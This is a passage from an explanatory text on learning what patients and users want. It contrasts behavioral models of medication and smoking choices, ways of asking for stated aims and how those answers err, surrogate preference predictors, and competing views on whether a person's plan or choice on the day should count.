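The drop to 11 is evidence that Nina probably meant what she said, since both Becker and Murphy's model and Gruber and Köszegi's predict that people who expect to quit usually start cutting down beforehand. If she had smoked more in that last week, that would not have shown she was insincere, since some people binge because they know they are about to stop.

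**If she was following a consistent plan,** Nina tried quitting, found it worse than she had expected, and decided against it. The learner then infers that a pack is worth more than \$35 to her and that the app should stop bothering her.

**If she is present-biased,** it is puzzling that she quit at all, since she faced withdrawal immediately on February 1. Her promise may have helped. Suppose a pack is worth \$25 to her on an ordinary day, and she buys when it is worth more than \$23. The embarrassment of breaking her promise adds \$4 to the immediate cost and raises the threshold to \$27, so she abstains. At a party, smoking is worth \$30 and she gives in. Once she has broken the promise, the extra \$4 no longer applies, so she smokes on ordinary days again. By her long-run standard, smoking had to be worth \$35, so she should not have smoked even at the party.

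**If cues set off her smoking,** she still wanted to abstain when she lit the first cigarette. The six cigarettes made her more sensitive to cues over the following days. The learner can infer nothing about how much she values a cigarette from her smoking at the party, and should give more weight to the nine days she didn't smoke.

If she smokes for relief, the important fact may be missing from the log. Perhaps she went to the party after a miserable week, and only the cigarettes helped.

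It is tempting to let the data choose. Suppose the learner gives the cue model a 2% chance of relapse on ordinary days and 40% at a party. The probability of nine clean days followed by a relapse at the party is then

$$0.98^9 \times 0.40 \approx 0.33.$$

A model with a steady 6% chance of relapse each day gives the same record a probability of $0.94^9 \times 0.06$, or about 0.03. The cue model's tenfold advantage is weaker evidence than it seems, because the 40% was chosen after looking at the log, and the present-bias explanation with its \$30 party fits just as well. Besides cues, parties have free cigarettes, alcohol and friends who smoke, all of which could make smoking more enjoyable. One relapse at a party therefore does very little to distinguish the explanations, and further observations would do more.

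| What the app could observe | Consistent plan | Present bias | Cues | Relief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the morning of the next party, does she want to smoke there? | Yes | No | No | Yes, if she expects to need it |
| Does a modest reward, offered once she has a craving, stop her? | Only if the cigarette was barely worth it | Often | Rarely | Less often when she feels worse |
| Does she smoke less with ashtrays and lighters out of sight but cigarettes still within reach? | No | No | Yes | No |
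| Does she smoke less once she has another way to feel better? | Somewhat | Somewhat | Yes, if stress is one of her triggers | Yes |

Real smokers will often fit more than one column, and each test needs many repetitions. The question about the morning is the easiest test to run and the most useful, because it separates the explanations under which Nina would welcome help from those under which she might not. If she says no before most parties and then smokes at them, the app has good reason to offer help, even before it knows whether rewards or fewer cues would work better. If she says yes week after week, when she is calm and nobody is pressing her, it may have been a mistake to treat her quit date as her settled aim.

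## Ask patients for their aims and check the answers

One way to collect a stated aim is to ask Nina, on the morning of a party, whether she wants to smoke there. Questions like this can help distinguish between explanations that fit a patient's behavior equally well. Patients A, B and C had identical bottle logs, but A would probably say that avoiding a stroke matters a lot, C would mention the side effects, and B might admit to not caring much. B might also say whatever the doctor seems to want to hear. To use such answers, a system needs several ways of asking and some idea of how often each gives a wrong answer.

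### What each kind of question adds

The simplest method is to ask people how much something matters to them, but they tend to say that nearly everything does. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analyzed how 1,396 people rated the importance of seven qualities in an AI system's answers. Four of the seven averaged more than 80 out of 100, and 33 people gave all seven the same score. A questionnaire about long life, comfort and independence could easily produce the same result.

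Ranking forces people to choose, but it gives only an order. Someone who ranks avoiding a stroke above avoiding nausea hasn't said how much nausea they would accept for a given reduction in stroke risk. A reward model needs that information to compare two drugs.

A discrete choice experiment can estimate it. Researchers show people pairs of invented treatments that differ in a few features and ask which they would choose. *Location, location, location*, which used the method to study COVID-19 vaccination among young adults in Britain, explains the theory behind it. Each option has a utility with a systematic part, which comes from the values people attach to its features, and a random part. This is the same structure as the logit formula. If treatment X lowers the risk of stroke by $\Delta r$ more percentage points than treatment Y but brings $\Delta n$ more days of nausea a month, then

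$$\ln\frac{P(\text{choose X})}{P(\text{choose Y})} = w_r\,\Delta r - w_n\,\Delta n.$$

Suppose X lowers stroke risk by 2 percentage points more than Y with no extra nausea, and people choose X 73% of the time. The left-hand side is 1, so $w_r$ is 0.5. When X also brings four extra days of nausea a month, the share choosing it falls to 50%, so $w_n$ is 0.25. One day of nausea a month is therefore as bad as half a percentage point of stroke risk. If people answer carelessly, both weights shrink, but their ratio stays the same as long as the carelessness is random.

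Distinguishing B from C requires varying burden and benefit separately. An experimenter can do this, but a bottle log records a single drug whose burden and benefit hardly change.

A patient may have to answer many questions before the weights are useful. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng tested how well GPT-4 could predict people's choices between treatments from their answers to other such choices. With 5 answers it was right 53% of the time, barely better than chance. With 10 it reached 64%, and more answers added little. Reed and Ozdemir's *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences*, which seems to describe the same work, explains that the 50 "patients" were synthetic, derived from real patients' choices about cancer care, so real people may be harder to predict.

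The other methods are better at finding out what a model should include than at measuring it.

| Method | What the patient does | What a reward model gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Says whether, or how much, something matters | The direction of a preference and a rough size | Nearly everything matters |
| Ranking | Puts aims in order | The order of the weights | No exchange rates |
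| Discrete choice experiment | Chooses between invented treatments | Weights and exchange rates | Hypothetical, long, and limited to the features on the list |
| Dilemma | Decides a hard case, such as whether to accept resuscitation that may leave them severely disabled | Which aim wins when two conflict | Answers to hard cases are less stable |
| Interview | Explains in their own words | Features that the designers missed, and reasons | Someone has to turn words into numbers |
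| Repeated check-in | Answers a short question on many days | How stable the aim is, and what changes it | People tire of answering |

An interview might be the only way to learn that a patient dreads having tablets at home, as in the refill example, because experimenters are unlikely to put that on a list of features.

### General priorities and concrete requests

Research on AI users, though not about health, suggests that people's general priorities can be a poor guide to their choices. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) showed 50 people pairs of invented emails and asked which one they would rather have AI help with. The participants then ranked four factors by importance. On average they put urgency first, but it had almost no correlation with their 750 choices, while the effort of writing the email had a correlation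 of 0.6.

A rule that weighted the factors by people's own rankings predicted 57.7% of the choices. Equal weights for all four factors predicted slightly more, 58.9%, and weights based on behavior predicted 61.3%. The gap between 57.7% and 61.3% is 27 choices out of 750, and effort had an average rank of 2.18, barely behind urgency at 2.06, so Lai and colleagues overstate the result when they call it a complete inversion of people's preferences.

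Urgency may also have made people more likely to want help with routine emails and less likely to want it with unfamiliar ones, although this pattern was not statistically significant. Opposing effects like these cancel out in an average. Similarly, a patient who says that side effects matter most might accept them from a cancer drug but refuse them from a statin, and both choices would be consistent with that answer.

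Chen and colleagues compared the qualities people said they valued in chatbots with their ratings of 29,347 chatbot answers. They built a computer measure of each quality, such as variety of vocabulary for creativity. On average, people who said they valued a quality did not give its measure noticeably more weight in their ratings. But they did favor chatbots that other participants perceived as strong on that quality. Their stated priorities were therefore informative, but the computer measures mostly failed to capture what they valued. A designer who hears that a patient values independence and measures it by daily steps could make the same mistake.

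Concrete requests were more informative. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave less weight to length when they rated later ones. For a health system, "nothing that makes me sleepy at work" is probably more useful than a high score for quality of life.

### How answers go wrong

Patients often keep their disagreements with clinicians to themselves. In 2018, Andrea Gurmankin Levy and colleagues published two online surveys of about 4,500 American adults. In one survey, 46% said they had at some point not told a clinician that they disagreed with a recommendation, and 31% said so in the other. The most common reason for withholding information of any kind was not wanting to be judged or lectured. A patient who agrees to take a tablet may therefore not intend to take it. A system working only from the record could mistake this for present bias, because in both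 cases the patient says yes and then misses doses.

The wording of a question can also change the answer. In a 1982 study by Barbara McNeil and colleagues, patients, doctors and students chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Surgery offered better odds of being alive after five years, but 10 in 100 patients died during or soon after the operation, and none died during radiation. When the researchers gave the figures as chances of survival, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% when they gave the same figures as chances of dying. Neither result clearly shows what people really prefer, so it is safest to give patients both versions.

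Calm people tend to underestimate how a craving or pain will affect them. In a study by Sayette and colleagues, described in *fMRI evidence of a hot-cold empathy gap*, smokers who weren't craving a cigarette underestimated how much they would value one when they were. Gary Badger and colleagues found a similar gap among people in treatment for heroin addiction. These patients put a higher value on an extra dose of their medicine, to be delivered five days later, when asked just before a dose than just after one.

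Asking at the moment of temptation doesn't solve this, because people can also err in the opposite direction. *Metacognitive deficits are associated with lower sensitivity to preference reversals* notes that smokers overestimate during a craving how much they will want to smoke later. Someone asked at a party at 11 p.m. may correctly say what they want for the next ten minutes but be wrong about what they will want next week.

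In a study published in 1984, Jay Christensen-Szalanski asked 18 women about pain relief before, during and after childbirth. A month before the birth and in early labor, they generally preferred to avoid anesthesia. During active labor, they shifted toward avoiding pain, and a month after the birth they tended to shift back. This return suggests that the pain itself changed their answers, since women who had simply learned what labor was like should have kept their new preference. The calm answer may still be wrong, because a person who is no longer in pain can forget how bad it was.

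People also overestimate how likely they are to follow through, like the gym members who predicted 11.5 visits and made 7.2. *The role of sigmoidoscopy in colorectal cancer screening* used a discrete choice experiment to predict attendance at bowel-cancer screening in Germany. The prediction agreed well with participants' stated intentions, but both were much higher than actual attendance. Two kinds of stated preference can therefore agree and still overstate what people will do. The paper recommends using such results to compare screening programs rather than to forecast attendance.

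Zhang, Anh Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction accuracy of discrete choice experiments in health-related research*, combined 10 studies that compared predictions with real choices. The experiments correctly predicted the choices of 89% of people who took up the treatment or service, but only 52% of those who did not. If half of a group takes up a service, a method with these error rates will predict that 69% will, and about a third of the people predicted to take it up will not. The rates differed widely between studies, so they may not apply to a particular clinic's patients.

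These are errors in predicting behavior, which is different from misreporting a goal. Asked a week ahead, Patient A says yes to taking 60% of tablets, but then takes 45%. A researcher who scored A's answers against the bottle log would treat the gap as a fault in the answers, even though the answers describe A's long-run values better than the log does. Low specificity in choice experiments could come from wishful answers, present bias, or obstacles such as a clinic that closes at five.

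Healthy people often misjudge what life with an illness is like. In a 2005 study by Jason Riis and colleagues, 49 people receiving kidney dialysis and 49 healthy people recorded their moods on handheld computers for a week. The dialysis patients were about as happy as the healthy group. The healthy group expected dialysis patients to be much less happy than the patients actually were, and the patients themselves thought they would have been happier if they had never been ill. A healthy person who says they would rather die than have dialysis may be making the same mistake. Mood doesn't reflect everything patients care about, though, and a happy dialysis patient may still badly want a transplant.

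Finally, people give different answers to the same question at different times. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people which of two invented patients should receive a kidney. They repeated six of these dilemmas twice in each session, over three to five sessions within about two weeks. On average, people changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the dilemma, and more often when the considerations were more evenly balanced.

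The participants were making choices about strangers, and people may be more consistent about their own care. Some participants also came to rely on fewer considerations over time, which could mean that they had worked out what mattered to them or that they were tired. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which, and that researchers need to ask people for their reasons. The same difficulty would arise with choices about people's own care.

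### When the patient cannot answer

When a patient is unconscious or has advanced dementia and can't state their aims, a surrogate, usually a relative, tries to make the decision the patient would have made. In a 2006 review by David Shalowitz and colleagues, surrogates predicted patients' treatment preferences correctly 68% of the time. That figure is an average, although *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) presents it as a level that surrogates rarely exceed.

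Surrogates have some of the same trouble as people forecasting their own future. According to the review *The economics of decision-making in dementia care and related life-limiting illness*, surrogates tend to rate a patient's quality of life lower than the patient does. One study found that people with dementia and their carers agreed more about the patient's present health than about imagined future situations.

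A personalized patient preference predictor, or P4, is software that learns from one person's words and choices instead of from statistics about similar people. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes a project in Singapore to build one. The system is meant to learn how a person's priorities, such as long life, comfort, independence and not burdening others, change from one situation to another. It then suggests a choice in a new situation, shows which values led to the suggestion and points out inconsistencies.

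Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, tested an early prototype called ACPAgent. In four workshops, 15 people trained the agent to represent them in decisions about their future care, and they agreed with it 86.7% of the time. This figure measures something different from the 68% for relatives' guesses. It may be easier for people to agree with an answer the agent proposes than for relatives to guess an answer they can't see. The sample is also small. If each person counts once, 86.7% is 13 people out of 15, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 62% to 96%.

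| Predictor | Result | What counted as right |
|---|---|---|
| Relatives and other surrogates | 68% correct | What the patient said they would want |
| GPT-4, in Cheng's main tests | About 70% correct | The choices of synthetic patients |
| ACPAgent | 86.7% agreement | Whether the participant agreed with the agent |
| Discrete choice experiments | 89% of those who acted, 52% of those who didn't | What people actually did |

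None of these studies used a reflective goal as the right answer. A predictor that matched patients' answers perfectly would also reproduce the effects of politeness, false beliefs about dialysis and question wording on those answers.

Mistrust of medicine can also make records misleading, and this is harder to notice. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* notes that Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of historical mistrust of medicine. Software trained on these orders might predict that a Black patient wants every possible treatment, when earlier Black patients had only doubted that doctors would keep trying to help them.

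A more basic objection is that a P4 is useful only in a narrow range of cases, though that range probably includes many patients. Nobody needs a prediction if a patient has left clear wishes about the situation, and the software has little to go on if they have left nothing relevant. Patients in between have left wishes that are relevant but not decisive. For example, a woman who has said she would refuse a ventilator if she could no longer recognize her children has given some evidence about whether she would want tube feeding, but not enough to settle the question.

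### Asking again after experience

Most systems that learn from people's feedback collect it immediately, before anyone has tried the advice. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built BITE, a browser extension that asks users to rate a chatbot conversation after it ends and again when it detects an email on the same subject, such as a booking confirmation after travel advice.

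Over two weeks, eight people twice rated how much they trusted a chatbot's answers in 71 conversations, with an average of 44 hours between ratings. Their trust changed in 40 cases and fell in 32 of those. One participant had confidently passed on a chatbot's account of a workplace policy, then learned from a colleague that the policy no longer existed.

The evidence is weak. The fall in trust was the only statistically significant change among the five ratings (p = 0.045), and five independent tests would produce at least one significant result by chance about 23% of the time. More than two thirds of the conversations BITE captured were about homework, and an email on the same subject doesn't prove that anyone followed the advice. Still, patients can hardly judge a drug's side effects before taking it, so the case for asking them twice doesn't depend on this study.

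People rarely update their stated aims unless something prompts them. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested a tool that lets people say which kinds of short YouTube videos they want to see more or less of. For 10 days, some of the 15 participants received occasional prompts while they browsed, and the rest had to open the tool themselves. The prompted group refined their preferences 11.5 times on average, and the others 0.14 times. Videos that people said they wanted made up 49% of the feed in the prompted group and 20% in the other.

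A health app that asks for a patient's goals at sign-up and leaves the patient to revise them will probably end up with outdated goals. However, the prompts in Compass also suggested new preferences, and a person who accepts a suggestion may be adopting an aim they didn't have before, so an app should record whether each aim came from the patient or from the app.

A system can also show people what it has inferred about them. In an experiment in *From Weights to Words* (2026), software used people's choices to infer what they cared about, stated its three main inferences in plain language and let them affirm or remove each one. If a system had inferred from the bottle log that Patient A cares little about strokes, it could show A that inference. A would probably remove it, which would reveal the mistake in a few seconds. Removing an inference should be as easy as affirming it, or polite patients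 may affirm ones that are wrong.

### A procedure for one patient

Suppose a man with a 24% risk of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years is deciding whether to take a statin. A clinic could find out what he wants as follows.

1. **Ask while he is calm, and in private.** Begin with an open question about what he hopes for and what he would hate, before anyone recommends anything. A form on a screen may get franker answers than a doctor across a desk.
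2. **State the trade-off in both directions.** If the drug cuts his risk by a quarter, 82 of 100 people like him will avoid a heart attack or stroke with it, compared with 76 without it. Put the other way, 18 will have one instead of 24. Then ask how small the benefit could be before he would say no. His answer gives the reward model an exchange rate.
3. **Record how sure he is and why.** "Fairly sure, because my brother had a stroke at 60" is easier to interpret six months later than a tick in a box. If the reason changes, the new answer may reflect new information. If only the answer changes, it may be noise.
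4. **Ask about side effects, cost and access separately.** Otherwise he may give "I don't want it" as his answer to a problem that a cheaper drug or a lower dose would solve.
5. **Ask again near the decision.** A good time is when he is about to skip a tablet, or on a day when his legs ache. Record how he feels along with the answer. The purpose is to see whether the two answers differ, and the clinic shouldn't assume that either one is right.
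6. **Recheck after experience.** Ask after a month on the drug, after any new symptom, and after a change in his health or family.
7. **Let him see and correct the record.** NORC's *Patient Preferences Workflow*, from an American research organization, recommends establishing good ways for patients to view and modify the preferences that their health systems hold.

This takes time, and most patients won't want to answer seven sets of questions about one tablet. For a cheap, safe drug, steps 1, 4 and 6 may be enough. The full procedure makes more sense for decisions that are hard to reverse or that patients often regret. If the calm answer and the later one still conflict, the clinic has to decide whose judgment counts, because asking better questions can't settle that.

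### How much weight an answer deserves

A learner should treat an answer as evidence with an error rate, as a doctor treats a blood test. Suppose a new patient's log looks just like those of A, B and C, so the learner first gives each of the three explanations a probability of one third.

The clinic now asks, "Does lowering your risk of a stroke matter a lot to you?" Suppose 95% of patients like A and C say yes, but so do 40% of patients like B, out of politeness. The clinic also asks whether the tablets make the patient feel ill. Suppose 80% of patients like C say yes, and 10% of patients like A and B do. The table shows the resulting probabilities under Bayes' rule.

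| Answers | A: present bias | B: cares little | C: side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| It matters | 41% | 17% | 41% |
| It matters, and the tablets don't make me ill | 61% | 26% | 14% |
| It matters, and the tablets make me ill | 11% | 4% | 85% |
| It doesn't matter much | 7% | 86% | 7% |

Two short questions help show whether a patient cares about preventing a stroke, which ten years of bottle-opening records could not, though in the third row there is still a one-in-four chance that the patient doesn't care much. A no is much more informative than a yes. Politeness pushes patients only toward yes, so a patient who tells a doctor that preventing a stroke doesn't matter much to them probably means it.

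The result depends heavily on how many indifferent patients say yes. If 80% do, perhaps because the doctor is watching, a yes lowers the probability of B only from 33% to 30%, so the clinic learns almost nothing. Changing how it asks would help more than analyzing the answer better.

Repeating the question adds very little if the patient makes the same error again, and someone who said yes to be polite last week will probably do so this week. If errors were instead independent, a second yes would lower the probability of B from 17% to 8%. A different kind of question, such as a choice between two treatments, is more likely to reveal an error in the first answer.

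Clinics can measure some of these error rates. Asking the same question twice shows how much answers vary at random, as it did for Keswani and colleagues, but a patient who always says yes out of politeness will look perfectly reliable. To measure politeness, a clinic could randomly assign patients to answer either to a doctor or privately on a screen. Suppose 82% say yes to the doctor and 70% say yes in private. If the private answers are honest and nobody says no just to defy the doctor, then 30 of every 100 patients would say no in private, and 12 of those 30 (40%) would say yes to the doctor.

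That experiment can't detect mistakes patients make in private, such as underrating a craving or overrating their own resolve. To find those mistakes, the clinic has to compare what patients expected with what they say afterward.

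## Decide whose judgment counts: the present choice or the considered aim

Suppose a clinic has learned all it can about Patient A from bottle logs, advance choices and conversations. A's choices fit a burden of 1, a later benefit of 2 and a $\beta$ of 0.4, so A wants to take next week's tablet but not today's. The clinic now knows the facts about what A values, but it still faces the moral question of whether A's plan or A's choice on the day should guide the people and software trying to help.

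The question arises even if nobody forces A to do anything. A competent adult may refuse a blood-pressure tablet for any reason, but the clinic must still decide whether to send reminders, which drug to suggest, and whether a program that raised A's adherence did A any good.

### Follow the choice on the day

The simplest answer is to follow what A does when the moment comes. A has to swallow the tablet, and may know things nobody else does, such as how badly last night went. Bernheim and Taubinsky (2018), in *Behavioral Public Economics*, give two reasons for deferring to people's judgment about their own lives: the life is theirs, and nobody else can directly observe how it feels to live it. Thoma (2020) describes humility about what is good for other people as a related attraction.

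We can defer to people's choices without counting their accidents as choices. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) gives the example of American visitors to Britain who are injured because they look only to the left before stepping into the road, although they know that the traffic comes from the right. They step in front of a car by mistake, so we can't infer that they wanted to.

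Bernheim and Taubinsky classify a choice as a mistake only if the person chooses differently when the options or their presentation change, and the original choice rests on a misunderstanding of the options or their consequences. Many SAMSON participants probably made such a mistake when they stopped taking statins, because they restarted after learning what was causing their aches.

A's skipped tablet is not a mistake by this definition. A would choose to take it if deciding a week ahead, but in both cases A understands what the tablet does.

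Naivety is easier to criticize than present bias itself, though. A naive patient who keeps postponing a check-up wrongly expects each week to go the week after. Because the patient misjudges what waiting will lead to, even an economist who defers to people's choices could call the postponement a mistake.

A makes two conflicting choices, first agreeing to take next week's tablet and then refusing it when it is due. A rule that always follows the latest choice needs a justification. The fact that A bears the burden of taking the tablet isn't enough, because A would also bear the burden of a stroke. A's knowledge of the circumstances doesn't justify the rule either if nothing has changed since last week except that the tablet is now due.

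### Follow the plan

Every day in May, A wants to take the tablet due on June 1, but on June 1 A prefers to skip it. Economists who use O'Donoghue and Rabin's long-run standard treat the June 1 preference as the error.

Bernheim and Taubinsky object that the beta-delta model doesn't show which judgment is the error. In A's decisions, only the weight on the burden changes. The benefit counts for 0.8 both times because it is in the future both times.

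| When A decides | Benefit | Burden | Score for taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A week ahead | 0.8 | 0.4 | +0.4 |
| On the day | 0.8 | 1 | −0.2 |

A supporter of the long-run standard would say that A gives the burden too much weight on the day. A critic could reply that A weighs it correctly on the day but too lightly when planning, because unpleasantness is easy to dismiss in advance. The two accounts predict the same choices, so Bernheim and Taubinsky prefer the neutral term "present focus" to "present bias".

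They also suggest that some economists may favor the long-run standard out of "type-A paternalism", in which successful workaholics impose their own priorities on others. Cardiologists may be prone to something similar. This is a reason to be suspicious of the standard, but it isn't evidence that A is better off skipping the tablet. They cite the adage that dying people rarely regret having spent too little time at the office, but this has little bearing on strokes, which can also ruin a person's ability to enjoy the moment.

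The clinic can't resolve this by asking A which of the two choices to follow. If it asks in advance, A answers from a distance, and the quality of judgments made from a distance is what's in dispute. If it asks on the morning itself, A answers with the tablet in hand. Asking that evening doesn't help, because A is again judging the burden from a distance.

The long-run standard therefore needs a moral argument as well as a model. A's own request for help could provide that argument. If A asks for reminders while calm and well informed, the clinic that sends them is doing what A requested and doesn't have to claim that A is irrational in the mornings. This argument covers only patients who have asked, and A can withdraw the request at any time.

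### Follow only what all the choices agree on

Bernheim and Rangel favor neither A's plan nor A's choice on the day. Under their rule, option $x$ is better than option $y$ if the person never chooses $y$ when $x$ is available. They prove that these rankings contain no cycles. The rule also never ranks an available alternative above the option the person chose, provided the analyst accepts that choice as a fair guide. Any other rule with this property ranks fewer pairs of options.

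Taking and skipping are unranked for A, who chooses each of them at some point. But the rule still puts limits on how much the tablet is worth to A. If the clinic offers a small reward $m$ on the day, A takes the tablet when

$$0.8 - 1 + m > 0,$$

which means when $m$ is above 0.2. A week ahead, A would choose to take it without any reward. So taking the tablet with a reward of more than 0.2 is better for A than skipping it. In the other direction, A would agree a week ahead to give up the tablet only for something worth more than 1 on that day, and on the day A would skip it for nothing. The tablet's worth to A therefore lies between −0.2, which is A's view on the day, and +1, which is the long-run view.

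Making the tablet easier to take can remove the conflict, so that nobody has to decide which judgment counts. If taking it with breakfast cut the burden from 1 to 0.7, A would choose to take it whether asked in advance or on the day.

The word "never" is hard to apply literally to real data. All three patients take their tablets on 45% of days, so a literal reading would leave taking and skipping unranked for B and C as well. An analyst has to compare choices made in similar circumstances, but a bottle log doesn't record those circumstances.

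Distant benefits are a bigger problem. Bernheim and Rangel also apply their rule to people who follow the beta-delta model, foresee their own future choices and may decide in stages. Let $u(x_t)$ be how good option $x$ is in period $t$, with having nothing in a period scored as zero. Then $x$ is better than $y$ only if

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}(\beta\delta)^t\,u(x_t) \;>\; u(y_0) + \beta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\delta^t\,u(y_t).$$

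The left-hand side multiplies by $\beta$ again for every period of delay, because present bias can affect each stage of the decision. Suppose a period is one day, $\beta$ is 0.95 and $\delta$ is almost 1. A benefit a month away then keeps about 21% of its value, and one a year away keeps less than a millionth. The rule could hardly ever rank a treatment that prevents strokes in twenty years above doing nothing. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that in such cases the rule may be useful for short-term procrastination but not for retirement planning.

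They also consider counting only decisions that settle a whole plan at once. For dividing spending over time, they prove that the best plan under this rule is the one the person would choose at the start. This comes close to the long-run standard if the first period is short. But it prioritizes the person's preferences at whatever moment the analyst picks as the start, and picking the morning when A's tablet is due would favor skipping it.

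### Follow what the patient wants to want

In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that people have desires about their own desires. A lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare explains the idea with two people addicted to a drug. Both want to take the drug and also want to abstain. One, the unwilling addict, wants the desire to abstain to win. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has no preference about which desire wins. A Pomona College course page quotes Frankfurt's view that the unwilling addict can meaningfully describe the desire for the drug as "a force other than his own".

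A clinic could ask A, "When you don't feel like taking your tablet, do you want that feeling to decide whether you take it?" If A says no, A has given the clinic a reason to help. If A says that missing some doses is fine, the clinic has learned something it couldn't infer from $\beta$, benefit and burden, because two patients with the same values for all three can answer differently.

It is less clear why a desire about desires should have more authority than the desire itself. If A's wish to be moved by the plan needs no further approval, A's wish to skip the tablet might not need any either. If the first wish does need approval, we have to ask whether A wants to have it, then whether A wants to want that, and so on. Bernheim and Rangel likewise argue that choices between choices have no natural level at which to stop, and that each level can contradict the one below.

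Such desires can also be harmful. A person with anorexia may want not to be moved by hunger, and someone may wish to be more disciplined only because a parent or doctor has shamed them. Patient B might say, "I wish I were the kind of person who cared about this." Following that wish would go against what B chooses both a week ahead and on the day.

### Doubt that there is a true preference to find

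Economists often try to work out what people would choose if they reasoned correctly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this approach assumes a rational agent inside each person, trapped in a psychological shell that distorts its choices. Economists who take this approach assume the inner agent is rational without explaining how it thinks, and they treat whatever it would want as the person's real interest.

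A understands what the tablet does, the risk of a stroke and the nuisance of taking the tablet in the morning. Even without any errors of reasoning, A may want to take it when planning and to skip it when it is due, so there may be no single preference for the clinic to discover.

In their 2020 book *Escaping Paternalism*, Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman also argue that people can be rational without having consistent preferences. A person who changes course may still be working out how much comfort to give up for health, and an economist who declares one answer correct would cut that process short.

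*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends the search for corrected preferences by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. On the structural account, a corrected preference doesn't require an inner agent. This seems right as a reply to the picture of a trapped inner self, but consistency alone doesn't favor taking the tablets over giving up the plan, since either would make A consistent.

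The criticism also applies to reflective goals. A may not have one until A has thought the matter through, and two equally careful conversations might lead to different answers. A clinic can still use reflective goals if it talks the matter through with A and records the result as A's current conclusion, open to change.

Those who reject hidden preferences tend to want policies that make choosing easier without pushing people toward a particular result. For A, this could mean affordable tablets, reminders that are easy to switch off, and a commitment contract if A asks for one. This view offers less guidance on defaults, because somebody has to decide whether the reminders are on or off before A says anything.

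### Where the verdicts differ

The table applies each view to the three patients on a typical day, assuming that the clinic knows the facts about them.

| View | A: present bias | B: cares little | C: side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the choice on the day | Skip | Skip | Skip this drug; take a gentler one |
| Follow the plan | Take | Skip | Skip this drug; take a gentler one |
| Follow only what all choices agree on | Unranked, but taking an easier tablet beats skipping | Skip | Skip this drug; take a gentler one |
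| Follow what the patient wants to want | Take, if A wants the plan to win | Skip, unless B wants to care more | Skip this drug, if C accepts that reason for skipping |
| Reject hidden true preferences | No verdict; keep both options easy | Leave the choice to B | Offer the gentler drug and let C choose |

Most of the disagreement is about A. Once the clinic knows why B and C miss tablets, it will nearly always do the right thing for them under any of these views, so a mistake about the facts is likely to do them more harm than choosing the wrong theory. The clinic can also help A without settling the argument, by making the tablet less of a nuisance.

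All of these views start from something in the patient. Some philosophers instead hold objective theories of well-being, on which certain things, such as adequate nourishment, are good for people whether or not they want them. If avoiding a stroke is one of those things, B ought to take the tablets on this view as well. Bernheim and Taubinsky reply that when a properly informed person disagrees with an analyst about what makes a good life, there is no objective reason to prefer the analyst's opinion. But B may not be properly informed, because B may not know that a stroke can take away speech or the use of a hand. The clinic can explain this without telling B how much to care.

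### Self-binding directives

Psychiatric clinicians sometimes have to overrule one of two conflicting judgments by the same patient. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* (Potthoff, Finke and colleagues, 2022) defines a self-binding directive as a document in which a person consents in advance to involuntary hospital admission and treatment during a future mental health crisis. If the person refuses when the crisis comes, the clinicians must override either the refusal or the directive.

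These documents are also known as Ulysses contracts, after the hero who told his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas when he heard the Sirens. They make most sense for illnesses that come and go. A person with bipolar disorder can be well for years between episodes of mania or depression, and has often learned from earlier ones what happens when treatment starts too late.

The best evidence on what patients think comes from *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021), which analyzed a survey of people on the mailing list of the charity Bipolar UK. Of 932 respondents who said a professional had diagnosed them with bipolar disorder, 719 (77%) thought self-binding was a good idea, 120 (13%) were neutral and 90 (10%) were against it.

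The researchers then examined 565 written explanations. Of the 463 supporters who gave one, 89% said illness distorts their thinking, and only 13% mentioned practical benefits, such as making sure they get treatment. Many described the change as becoming someone else, and one wrote that giving staff permission in advance "gives back the power to me".

Most of these 565 people had relevant experience, as 62% had been in hospital for their mental health and 34% had been detained under mental health law. Past detention was more common among supporters (36%) than among opponents (25%), although that difference could be due to chance.

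The 77% figure is less reliable than it looks. Only 5.6% of the people on the mailing list completed the survey or a parallel one for carers, and people who had left mental health services in anger may never have joined the list. The question opened with the statement that some people think self-binding is a good idea, which may have encouraged agreement. It was also about following a person's advance care plan during an episode even if they no longer agree with it, and did not mention forced treatment. People can use a care plan to refuse a treatment as well as request one, so some supporters may have wanted protection from doctors.

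Approving of the idea is also different from signing a document. The review *Advance Decision Making in Bipolar* cites two surveys on the use of ordinary advance documents in England and Wales. In one, about 11% of people with bipolar disorder had made a formal request for treatment and 10% a formal refusal. In the other, the figures were 17% and 6%. Some people may never have heard of these documents, so the low figures don't show that people would refuse to use them.

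### The role of decision-making capacity

Decision-making capacity is the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. Under the law in England and Wales, the test is whether the person can understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate a decision. Most respondents who wrote explanations in the bipolar survey seemed to assume that a directive should take effect only when someone has lost this ability.

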